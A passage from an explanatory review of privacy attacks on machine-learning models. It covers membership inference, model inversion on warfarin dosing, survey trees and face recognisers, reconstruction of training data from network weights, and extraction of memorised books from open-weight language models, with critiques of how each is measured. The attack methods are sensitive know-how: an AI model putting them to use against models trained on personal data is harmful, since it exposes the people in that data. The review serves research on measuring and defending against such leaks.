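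*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) disputes even this case. Experiments draw members and non-members from the same population, so when a model is trained on lung cancer patients, everyone the attacker tests is already known to have the disease. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but a real attacker could test a colleague whose health they know nothing about and learn something new from a positive result. How often that result would be right is uncertain, because the experiments did not test healthy people.

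Domingo-Ferrer also sets a high standard by asking whether an inference is unequivocal. An attacker may be satisfied with a probability, which depends on how likely membership was beforehand:

odds after the attack = likelihood ratio × odds before

The ratio of 16 from the LiRA example raises a 50% chance of membership to 94% and a 1% chance to 14%. A person with a 14% chance can still convincingly deny being a member, although an employer or insurer might treat them differently anyway. Raising a 1% chance to 91% would take a ratio of 1,000.

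Ratios that high do occur for a few unusual records. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, LiRA identified 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.001%. If 1% of candidates were members, about 96% of the records it flagged would be members, though it would still miss nearly all members.

Carlini and colleagues chose the threshold for this test using the target's own members and non-members, which a real attacker could not do. Jebreel and colleagues, who include Domingo-Ferrer, had the attacker take the threshold from the reference models. They then measured precision, the share of the attacker's claims of membership that were correct, when 1% of candidates were members. For their CIFAR-10 classifier with stronger measures against overfitting, precision averaged 67% and varied widely between target models. For the classifier without those measures, the change of threshold made little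 difference to precision. The confident attack on outliers is therefore a danger mainly when a developer has done little to prevent overfitting. The researchers add that an attacker with even moderate precision can get a list of people to investigate further.

They also found that retraining a model on different random samples of the same data changed which records LiRA flagged. This makes it hard for the model's owner to find and remove vulnerable records in advance. People in the data can still be exposed, because an attacker needs only the released model. If the attacker correctly identifies someone whose record was used to train that model, the finding remains correct even if another training run would have exposed someone else.

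## Did model inversion recover training data, or only what a class looks like?

A membership test starts from a complete record, whereas in model inversion the attacker has less, perhaps a record with one field missing or only a person's name, and uses the model to infer the rest. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) named the attack and targeted models that recommend doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

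The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference. Researchers often keep patients' genetic data private but publish the dosing models they train on it. Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear model, like the clinic's but with more inputs, on 2,644 patients from an international data set, and set aside another 853.

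### Guessing a gene from a dose

The attacker has the model, the patient's actual dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each genotype is and how large the model's errors tend to be. For each possible genotype v, the attacker fills in the missing field, runs the completed record x′ through the model f, and computes

score(v) = Pr[actual dose, given the prediction f(x′)] × Pr[v]

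The attacker guesses the genotype with the highest score. If other fields are missing too, the attacker adds up each genotype's scores over all the possible values of those fields, weighted by how common the values are.

Suppose the model predicts a dose of 42, 32 or 22 milligrams a week for a patient with no, one or two copies of a variant, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 milligrams. Among all patients, 30% have no copies, 34% have one and 36% have two. If a patient takes 24 milligrams a week, the probabilities of no, one and two copies are about 4%, 36% and 60%, so the attacker guesses two.

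The attack guessed a patient's VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, which 75% of patients have.

### Patients outside the data

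The dosing model is useful because VKORC1 affects the dose, and the attack uses the same relation to infer a patient's VKORC1 variant from the dose. Shokri and colleagues object that this relation is a scientific fact about all patients, whether or not their records were in the training data. They cite Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, who argues that such an inference need not breach privacy. He distinguishes secrets that people can keep by withholding their data from facts that others can infer without it. By this standard, the warfarin patient's VKORC1 variant is a fact of the second kind, as is the cancer risk of Dwork's smoker.

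Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on patients they had held out of training, which tests the objection. For VKORC1, the attack was 3 percentage points more accurate on the training patients than on the held-out ones. The difference for CYP2C9 was 1.5 points. A gap also appeared on average across 100 other splits of the data. The attack would therefore have gained roughly 19 of its 22 points over the baseline for VKORC1 even against someone who had never taken part.

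*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* turns this comparison into a definition:

advantage = Pr[right guess for a training patient] − Pr[right guess for a patient from the population]

For VKORC1 this is 0.03. Salem and colleagues' formula, which compares the attacker with someone who lacks the model, gives 0.34. The 0.34 measures how much publishing the model helps an attacker, while the 0.03 measures the risk a patient takes by contributing a record. Francis and Wagner (2024) find that other prominent attack papers also overstate the risk, some because they lack a correct baseline for statistical inference.

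The remaining 3 points of accuracy are still a leak, despite the critique. Shokri and colleagues note that an attacker could measure this extra accuracy only by already knowing who was in the data, which makes the leak harder to exploit. An average of 3 points could also hide a larger effect on a few patients with unusual records.

An attacker can target this part directly by filling in each possible genotype and running a membership test on each resulting record. According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, this method beat the warfarin attack by a significant margin when the model was heavily overfitted.

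Fredrikson and colleagues also tried differentially private training. At ε = 1, they could no longer detect a difference between training patients and others, which is what the guarantee is meant to achieve. But the attack on VKORC1 also fell to only 5 points above the baseline, because the noise had damaged the relation between gene and dose, which doctors also need the model to capture. In simulated clinical trials, dosing with private models at ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the usual fixed starting dose.

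### Survey answers in decision trees

The same comparison came out very differently in a 2015 study by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They attacked two decision trees that users had published on BigML, a service for training and sharing models. One came from a survey about steak, risk-taking and whether people had ever cheated on a partner, with 332 usable responses. The other came from 16,127 responses to questions about marriage and whether people had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

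A decision tree sends each record down a path of simple questions, and BigML disclosed how many training records had followed each path. An attacker who knows all but one of a person's answers can try "yes" and "no" for the missing one and see which path the record would take. If nine training respondents followed the path for "yes" and one the path for "no", "yes" is the better guess, unless "yes" is very rare overall.

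On the steak survey, the attack identified 21% of the people who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. On the marriage survey, it identified only 0.7% of the people who had watched such films, again with no false positives. Without the path counts, 14% of its positive identifications were wrong on the steak survey and 61% on the marriage survey.

The perfect precision is based on few people. About 17% of the 332 respondents admitted cheating, and the attack identified about 12 of them. A method that was right 80% of the time would still get 12 out of 12 right in about one attempt in 15. On the marriage survey, the attack identified about 20 people.

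Everyone in these tests had contributed to the published trees. To see what difference that made, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data and ran the attack on both halves. Precision was as much as 70 percentage points higher for people in the training half, and recall (the share of "yes" answers found) was as much as 20 points higher. Their summary also gives a 593-fold improvement in precision on the steak survey, which is hard to believe and may be a mistake for 593%. A 593-fold improvement would mean that fewer than 0.2% of "yes" guesses about people outside the training half were right, when guessing "yes" for people at random would be right about 17% of the time.

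Even the smaller figures are far above the 3 points in the warfarin study, so these trees did leak the respondents' own answers. When only one or two respondents followed a path, it describes those respondents, much as the clinic's weight v described the one patient with a rare disease. An outsider with the same known answers reaches the same part of the tree, but their missing answer may well be different.

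### Faces from a name

In the study's other attack, the attacker knows only a name that a face recognition model can output. Let f(x) be the model's confidence that image x shows the named person. The attacker starts with a black image, defines a cost

c(x) = 1 − f(x)

and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers it:

new x = old x − λ × (slope of c with respect to x)

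The search ran for up to 5,000 steps with a step size λ of 0.1. As in gradient matching, the attacker adjusts the input and keeps the parameters fixed. But a shared gradient depends on one particular photograph, whereas the name applies to every photograph of that person.

The simplest of the three models attacked had a single layer, with one weight per pixel for each person. Training changes those weights by a slope times the pixel values, so it adds each person's own photographs to that person's weights and subtracts portions of everyone else's. Changing an image to raise the model's confidence in a name adds this pattern to the image. The result is a blend of the person's photographs, with much of what all the faces share removed.

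Fredrikson and colleagues trained the models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They then showed online workers each reconstruction alongside five photographs and asked which one matched, if any. The models had not trained on the photographs of the target that workers saw, so workers had to recognize the person rather than match a picture.

For the single-layer model, 75% of answers were right, and workers picked out the target up to 87% of the time when it was among the five. Random guessing would be right just under 20% of the time. Reconstructions from the two deeper networks were fainter or blurrier, and workers did worse on them, though still at least twice as well as chance. The study also reports nearly 95% accuracy for "skilled" workers on the single-layer model, but workers counted as skilled only if they were at least 75% accurate, so a high score is unsurprising.

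Shokri and colleagues argue that model inversion produces an average of a class, and that the average is recognizable only when the whole class is one person. They ran the attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a class contains many different trucks or birds. None of the ten images showed a recognizable object, and the best vaguely resembled the average truck. Melis and colleagues raised a similar objection to the GAN attack on collaborative training.

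The test that settled the warfarin case can't be applied directly to faces. The warfarin model still applies to the gene and dose of a patient outside the data, but the face model has no name for a person outside its data, so there is nothing to invert. Removing one of someone's seven photographs would change the blend only slightly, while removing all seven would remove their name from the model. The attack reveals little about any single photograph, but it can show an attacker what a stranger looks like. Whether it recovers training data depends on whether the record being protected is the photograph or the person. Computing exact training examples from the weights requires other methods.

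### Searching an image generator

Adjusting pixels works poorly on deep networks because many images that look nothing like a face can raise the model's confidence. Later attacks avoid such images by using a generator G, a network trained on public photographs that turns a list of numbers w into a realistic face. The attacker searches over w instead of over pixels. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form, which is to find the w that minimizes

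−log Pr[name | G(w)] + λ × penalty(w)

The first term falls as the target model becomes more confident in the name. The second term uses public information to keep the search among plausible faces, and λ here sets its weight.

Every image from this search looks like a real person regardless of what the target model has retained, so a sharp, lifelike result is not evidence that the face is the right one. The generator supplies the skin, hair and lighting, and the target model only influences which of the generator's possible faces is chosen. In these experiments the public photographs exclude the people targeted by the attack, so the generator alone contains no information about which face belongs to which name.

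### Grading the reconstructions

Researchers normally check a reconstruction with a second network, trained on the same private photographs to recognize the same people. The reconstruction counts as a success if the second network classifies it as the target. Recent attacks often score above 90% by this measure.

Ho and colleagues argue that most of these scores are misleading. The attack searches for whatever makes one classifier confident, which may include patterns that mean nothing to a person. Another classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task tends to respond to the same patterns. They therefore gave Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model, each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. On real photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of pairs showing the same person and 4% of pairs showing different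 people.

They re-scored 27 combinations of attack, model and data, five of which are in the table. FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs, FFHQ contains photographs from Flickr, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's public images | Success, standard grading | Success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
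| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

No combination reached 80% by Gemini's grading. The two IFGMI rows have the same type of target network and the same private photographs, but the success rate fell from 34.5% to 1.6% when the generator was trained on art. The recovered image therefore depends heavily on the generator. The target model still contributes something, since a random face should match about as rarely as the pairs of different people did.

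To test their explanation, Ho and colleagues gave the standard grading network the PPA reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, and it accepted 89% of them. It accepted under 1% of real photographs of other people with randomly assigned names. This is good evidence that the standard grade is unreliable, but meaningless patterns may not fully explain why. The grading network has to choose one of 530 people, which is a less strict test than Gemini's, so a face with some of the target's features could be the best match without being a convincing likeness.

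Gemini's grades also need checking against human judgment. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. In a separate comparison with people, Gemini's false positive rate was 15% and the standard grader's was 44%. Gemini is clearly better, but a success rate of 28% by its grading could still be well above what people would report. The standard grader's 44%, though, is much lower than most of the false positive rates calculated with Gemini as the reference, some of which exceed 90%.

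A high score does not necessarily mean that the attack revealed anything private, either. In a test on a model that recognizes dog breeds, 75% of reconstructions passed Gemini's check, but what a breed looks like is public knowledge.

### Changing the grader

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) argued that standard tests often understate the leak. They scored the same images with two versions of one grading network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, which pushes it towards features that people can see.

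| Target model (FaceScrub) | Ordinary grader | Adversarially trained grader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

On these photographs, each grader gave its highest score to images from a model trained in its own way. That fits Ho and colleagues' warning about similar networks, although on CelebA the adversarially trained grader also scored the ordinary model slightly higher (51.8% compared with 45.9%). Smith and colleagues don't treat either grader as the truth, but they think the ordinary one misses visible facial structure in images from adversarially trained models. The gradients an attacker gets from those models do trace eyes, noses and mouths more clearly.

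They also found that attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to privacy. Changing the attack's loss function and taking steps ten times as large raised the ordinary grader's score from 82.3% to 96.9% for the undefended model, and from 10.5% to 69.2% for a model defended with negative label smoothing. The ordinary grader may exaggerate both increases. But the defended model's reconstructions also moved much closer to the private photographs, as measured by a separate face recognition network, so the defense had mostly hindered one version of the attack.

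The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both ran PPA against ordinary ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. Ho and colleagues' correction lowered the success rate from 87% to 30%, and Smith and colleagues' rate fell from 82% to 46% when a second network graded the results. The usual success rate is probably much too high for an ordinary model. It may be too low for an adversarially trained one, though human judges would be better evidence of that than a second network.

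All these grades measure whether a face looks like the right person. Researchers could test whether the attack recovers anything specific to the training photographs by comparing each reconstruction with those photographs and with others of the same person that were not used in training. If the reconstruction were no closer to the training photographs than to the others, the attack would have recovered only the person's appearance.

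## Can training examples be computed from the final weights alone?

When training has fully converged, the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero. In a simple model, someone who knows every record but one can use this to calculate the missing record exactly. Suppose the clinic trains f(x) = wx + b on three patients until the loss stops falling, and ends with w = 0.75 and b = 1.75. The attacker knows that one patient had one earlier admission and stayed two days, and that another had three earlier admissions and stayed five days. Their gradients at these weights are (0.5, 0.5) and (−3, −1), which add up to (−2.5, −0.5), so the third patient's gradient must be (2.5, 0.5). Dividing 2.5 by 0.5 gives five earlier admissions. The model predicts a stay of 5.5 days for such a patient, and the bias gradient of 0.5 means that this is half a day too long, so the patient stayed five days.

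Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved that this kind of exact recovery works for a broad family of models, including linear and logistic regression, as long as training reaches the single lowest point of the loss. They call the attacker an informed adversary. Neural networks have no single lowest point, so the attacker instead trains many reference models, each on the known records plus a different extra picture. The attacker then trains another network to output the extra picture from a model's weights. This method recovered clear likenesses of training pictures from image classifiers, including a convolutional network with 55,000 parameters. It worked much better when the attacker knew the starting weights, which are available to anyone when a developer fine-tunes a public model.

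Balle and colleagues acknowledge that such a well-informed attacker is unrealistic, but it makes a useful stress test because a defense that stops this attacker also stops anyone who knows less. A developer, who has all the records, can also use it to check how much a model holds about any one of them. Differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker. In the experiments, values of ε too large to prevent membership inference by an informed attacker still prevented reconstruction. This is plausible because reconstructing a picture means recovering thousands of numbers, while membership inference needs only one yes-or-no answer.

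### Weights as a sum of gradients

An attacker who knows none of the records needs an equation that contains all of them. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a theorem that provides such an equation for certain binary classifiers.

Let Φ(θ; x) be the network's output for input x, where θ is the list of all its weights. A positive output means class +1 and a negative one means class −1. If y is the correct class, yΦ is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The examples with the smallest yΦ are the ones nearest the decision boundary. The theorem describes what happens when training continues after the network has classified every example correctly:

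1. The loss, log(1 + e^(−yΦ)), is still above zero, and larger weights reduce it further, so the weights keep growing.
2. The examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient. If two examples have yΦ of 1 and 2, the slope of the loss is 2.3 times as steep for the first. Once the weights have grown enough to multiply both outputs by ten, it is about 22,000 times as steep.
3. Training then adds almost nothing except the gradients of the nearest examples, and the direction of θ, meaning the ratios between the weights, settles down.

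In the limit, the weights satisfy

θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and class of training example i, and ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output, not its loss, with respect to the weights. Each λᵢ is a nonnegative multiplier that is zero for every example except those nearest the boundary. This equation is the stationarity condition, one of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which identify candidate solutions to a constrained optimization problem. The problem here is to find the smallest weights for which yΦ is at least 1 on every training example.

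A support vector machine solves the linear version of this problem. The clinic's SVM had a weight of 0.5, and its support vectors were a patient with three admissions and one with seven. Both multipliers are 1/8, so the equation gives 1/8 × 7 − 1/8 × 3 = 0.5.

The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, for example, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight. Biases in the first layer are allowed, but biases in later layers and connections that skip layers generally break this property. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps and endless training, so a real network satisfies the equation only approximately.

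### Searching for the training set

Golbari and colleagues use this equation to test records that the attacker already has. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, had earlier used it to search for the records themselves. Their attacker fills a set of candidate images with random numbers, gives half of them each label, and assigns each a random multiplier. The attacker then adjusts the images and multipliers to minimize

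‖θ − Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

with penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the allowed range. This resembles gradient inversion, but the attacker has to find all the relevant examples at once. The attacker doesn't need to know the size of the training set, only to use at least twice as many candidates as there are examples. Surplus candidates can end up with a multiplier of zero or as duplicates.

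The main experiments used networks with three fully connected layers, two with 1,000 neurons each. One network was trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images to distinguish animals from vehicles, and another on 500 MNIST images to distinguish odd from even digits. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million parameters, each of which gives one equation. The unknowns are its 500 training images and their multipliers, about 1.5 million values in total. The best 45 reconstructions from each network closely resembled training images, with some noise. Model inversion on the same networks produced only blurry class averages.

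Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates for 500 images. They then used the training images, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to pick out the good candidates and average those closest to each image. The good reconstructions tended to be of images near the decision boundary, as the theorem predicts, because only those examples appear in the equation. With so many candidates, some might resemble a training image by chance, but such matches would not be more common for images near the boundary.

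The networks were also trained in an unusual way, starting with extremely small weights in the first layer and making a million passes over the data. The attack produced images of similar quality after 10,000 training passes, and it also worked on a network trained in batches of 50. With ordinary starting weights, the results were noticeably worse, even for training sets of 10 or 50 images.

### More classes, weight decay and public features

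Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes. They counted a reconstruction as good if it scored at least 0.4 on a standard measure of image similarity, a threshold they chose by eye. They recovered 40 images from a two-class network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and 101 from a ten-class network trained on the same number. They attribute this to networks with more classes having more boundaries between them, so that more training examples lie close to a boundary. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly.

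They also showed that weight decay can take the place of endless training. Weight decay adds a penalty, (c/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. When training converges, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the gradients from the examples:

θ = −(1/c) × Σ sᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where sᵢ is the slope of example i's loss with respect to the network's output. This has the same form as the stationarity condition but holds for any smooth loss. With suitable weight decay, the attack worked on networks with ordinary starting weights, and on a small network with one convolutional layer. Jebreel and colleagues later included stronger weight decay among the measures that weakened membership inference. The two findings come from very different networks, but they suggest that a measure that hinders one attack may help another.

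The number of neurons needed to recover the training images rises with the size of the training set. For a classifier trained on ten images, layers of little more than ten neurons were enough to recover the whole set. For 500 images, the attack recovered at most 8%, even with layers of 1,000 neurons. The largest test used 5,000 images and layers of 10,000 neurons, for a total of about 130 million parameters, or 26,000 per image. The attack recovered some of those images, at lower quality.

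These networks were too small and inaccurate for most practical uses. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024), Oz, Yehudai and colleagues attacked a more common design. Developers with little data often use a large public model to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, then train only a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz and colleagues trained such classifiers on 100 photographs of food or of plants and animals, each represented by 768 numbers. Most of the two-class models were over 95% accurate on new photographs.

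The attack first recovers embeddings from the small classifier, then searches for an image that the public model would turn into each embedding. Many of the resulting 224 × 224 images clearly resembled particular training photographs, but the quality depended on the public model. For CLIP, which links images to text, the attack needed an image generator, and its output sometimes showed the same kind of thing as the original without otherwise resembling it, which is weaker evidence of a leak.

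Repeated searches produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings, and turning each one into an image took about half an hour. Oz and colleagues first used the training data to choose which 40 to convert. They then developed a method that groups similar candidates and converts one representative of each group, without using the training data. This removes one of the main objections to calling the earlier experiments an attack.

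### Different data sets, same weights

Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that for ReLU networks it has infinitely many. As long as the same neurons stay active, every gradient in the equation changes linearly with the input. An attacker can therefore replace one example with two others on either side of it:

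x + αν, with multiplier λβ/(α + β)

x − βν, with multiplier λα/(α + β)

Here ν is a direction, and α and β are the distances moved. Suppose a patient with four earlier admissions has a multiplier of 6. Taking α = 1 and β = 2 replaces this patient with two invented ones, one with five admissions and a multiplier of 4, and the other with two admissions and a multiplier of 2. The multipliers still add up to 6, and the admissions weighted by the multipliers still add up to 24 (4 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 6 × 4). If the same neurons are active for all three patients, the equation depends only on these two totals, so it holds for both the real patient and the invented pair. The same calculation in reverse merges two real patients into an invented one.

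The invented patients give different outputs from the real one, so someone who knew the output for the nearest examples could reject them. But Refael and colleagues proved that this check can also fail in a two-layer network that satisfies the conditions exactly. Suppose one pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image. Each image can then be split into two copies, one with that pixel set to 1,000 and the other with it set to −1,000. The first-layer weights are sums of training images, so the weights for that pixel are 0 and changing it doesn't affect the network's output. The same holds for any direction in which every training image has a component of 0, and the invented images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

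Anyone who knows that pixel values run from 0 to 1 can rule out those two copies. Haim and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to choose starting values and to penalize impossible pixels. Their results are therefore consistent with the theorem, which shows that the equation alone is not enough and that the attacker also relies on background knowledge. Such knowledge is often easy to get, since the range of a pixel value is public and the range of a patient's age is obvious. But it only narrows the set of solutions and doesn't make the solution unique. A set of 500 CIFAR-10 images leaves at least 2,572 of 3,072 possible directions unused, and small changes along many of them would keep every pixel within its range.

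Refael and colleagues tested the role of this knowledge by shifting the pixel values by an amount unknown to the attacker and adjusting one of Haim and colleagues' networks to match. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed completely. Many of the failed reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as merging would produce. Refael and colleagues suggest a secret shift as a defense but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to infer it from the model.

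They also conclude that longer training makes the attack harder. A real network satisfies the equation only up to some error, and their theorem guarantees that an example can be split by at least a certain distance. In an unused direction, halving the error doubles this distance if nothing else changes. But they did not compare networks trained for different lengths of time, and a larger guaranteed distance means only that more distant solutions exist, not that a search will end at one. In earlier experiments, Haim and colleagues had found the opposite, that longer training improved the reconstructions. Both can be true if the attacker's background knowledge keeps the search away from the distant solutions.

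### Conditions for a unique answer

Two papers from 2026 identify cases in which the weights determine the data, at least approximately. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that raise each neuron's value to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU. If the power is one, the weights determine only a single weighted sum of all the examples. If it is two, they determine only how the input fields vary together. If it is three or more, they can determine every example near the boundary.

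Splitting an example changes the equation when it contains a third power, because a third power is not linear. The patient with four admissions contributes 6 × 4³ = 384 to the weighted sum of cubes. The two invented patients contribute 4 × 5³ + 2 × 2³ = 516, so they would not reproduce the weights.

The proof assumes that the network satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, that all input vectors have the same norm, and that no input is a weighted sum of the others. It also requires a very wide layer, with at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons for third powers and inputs with d fields. Records with ten fields require only 55 neurons, but the assumption about weighted sums then allows at most ten records. CIFAR-10 images require about 4.7 million neurons, compared with 1,000 in the networks researchers have usually attacked.

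Shen and colleagues also improved the search by splitting a candidate in two whenever progress stalls. Their experiments on ordinary ReLU networks provide some support for Refael and colleagues, because fitting the weights more closely did not always bring the candidates closer to the training data. When Shen and colleagues ran Haim and colleagues' search without splitting, the error in the equation kept falling, but the images improved at first and then got worse.

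*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights before and after training, so the attacker must know the starting weights. Loo and others proved in 2023 that this approach recovers the whole training set from an infinitely wide network. Tansley and colleagues proved a version for finite networks in which the first layer stays at its random starting values and only the last layer is trained. If all training examples are at least a distance Δ apart and the network is wide enough, with high probability every example has a reconstruction within Δ of it.

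Under this guarantee, a reconstruction can still differ from the original by almost as much as the two most similar training examples differ from each other. The required width also depends on an unspecified constant, so the theorem can't be used to check whether a particular network is wide enough. The proof assumes squared loss, training to an exact minimum, inputs of equal length and a smooth activation function with bounded values, such as a sigmoid. It also assumes that the attacker's search finds the best possible solution.

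The required width is smaller if the data vary in only a few directions. An attacker can find those directions in networks whose first layer is trained, because each update to a first-layer neuron is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a slope. On artificial data that varied in 30 of 60 directions, using those directions roughly halved the required width. The attack also worked reasonably well on networks the theorem does not cover, namely ReLU networks with up to five layers, trained on 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images.

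Both proofs exclude ReLUs, whose piecewise linearity makes splitting possible, so neither conflicts with the argument about splitting. Refael and colleagues cite an earlier guarantee for the original attack, but it relies on restrictive assumptions, such as inputs with a single field. For the ReLU networks used in most of the experiments, nobody has yet shown how much background knowledge is enough to make the answer unique.

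### The distance to large models

Golbari and colleagues put the limit of these attacks at a few thousand training examples and note that most of them require simple, fully connected networks. Buzaglo and colleagues add that they used networks with only a few layers and no connections that skip layers, and trained them for many passes on unaltered images. The small classifiers trained on public features come closest to real use. These experiments make it plausible that a hospital would risk leaking scans if it trained such a classifier on 100 of them and published it, although Oz and colleagues did not test medical images.

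Large language models are far outside this range. They use skip connections and do not fit their training data perfectly, so the theorem does not apply to them. They also have too few parameters for the amount of data they are trained on. The network that learned from 500 CIFAR-10 images had more than twice as many equations as unknowns, whereas a large language model can have almost 1,900 unknown tokens for every equation. Shen and colleagues point out that recovering a whole training set is generally impossible when the unknowns outnumber the equations. It may still be possible to recover the few passages that a model has stored especially well, but solving for the entire training set at once is not a promising way to find them.

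For now, methods that work directly on language models' weights recover much coarser information. *WARP* (2026) uses the weights of BERT and a small GPT-2 to estimate what share of the training data came from each of several domains. The average errors were 4.6 and 10.4 percentage points, about a third lower than with the best earlier method. The estimates do not identify any individual text.

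## How much training text can be read back out of language models?

Language models are trained to continue text, so someone may be able to extract a memorised passage without solving for it, by giving the model the start and having it generate the rest. Researchers measure this by splitting a training passage into a prefix, which they give the model, and a suffix, which they try to get back.

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of getting a 50-token suffix word for word is the product

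p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each factor is the probability of the correct token, given the prefix and the correct tokens before it. If every factor is 0.99, p is about 0.6, so someone who entered the prefix ten times would get the exact suffix about six times. If every factor is 0.9, p is only 0.5%, and if every factor is 0.5, it is about one in a quadrillion.

Chance can't explain a p of 0.6 for ordinary prose. A writer could nearly always have chosen another name, adjective or turn of phrase, so a model that had learned only general English would give many of the 50 tokens a low probability. Four tokens with a probability of 0.1 each bring p down to 0.0001, even if the other 46 each have a probability of 1. Text that is easy to continue without having seen it, such as a list of consecutive numbers, can have a high p without being memorized.

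Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a suffix as extracted if the probability p that the model generates it is at least 0.1%. For a 50-token suffix, that requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. One pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the passage, so they can calculate p without generating any text. An older test takes the model's most likely token at every step and checks whether the result matches the suffix, which can miss passages that are easy to extract. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.4, while another token has 0.6 at that position, the older test fails, but random sampling produces the suffix about one time in four.

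Domingo-Ferrer describes the first experiments, in which Carlini, Liu and others planted random secret sequences in training data in 2019 and tried to recover them from the trained models. The models memorised the sequences early in training, and of the defenses tested, only differentially private training fully prevented this. Domingo-Ferrer objects that random sequences are outliers, so the test gives a pessimistic picture. In 2021, Carlini and others extracted training text from GPT-2 without planting any. The same group reported in 2023 that extraction succeeds more often with larger models, longer prompts, and passages repeated in the training data.

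### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Those studies mostly reported averages over random passages, but copyright lawsuits are usually about whether a model contains a particular work. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured individual books. They took 200 from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. Half were picked at random, and the rest were chosen deliberately to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

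They tested 14 open-weight models. For each book, they slid a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, using the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. Their measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall in at least one suffix whose p reaches a chosen threshold.

The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Llama is Meta's family of models, and Pythia is an older research model. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

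| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

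At the standard threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96%. The model had also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, models of similar size from other developers, had coverage of only about 4% and 6% for *The Alchemist*.

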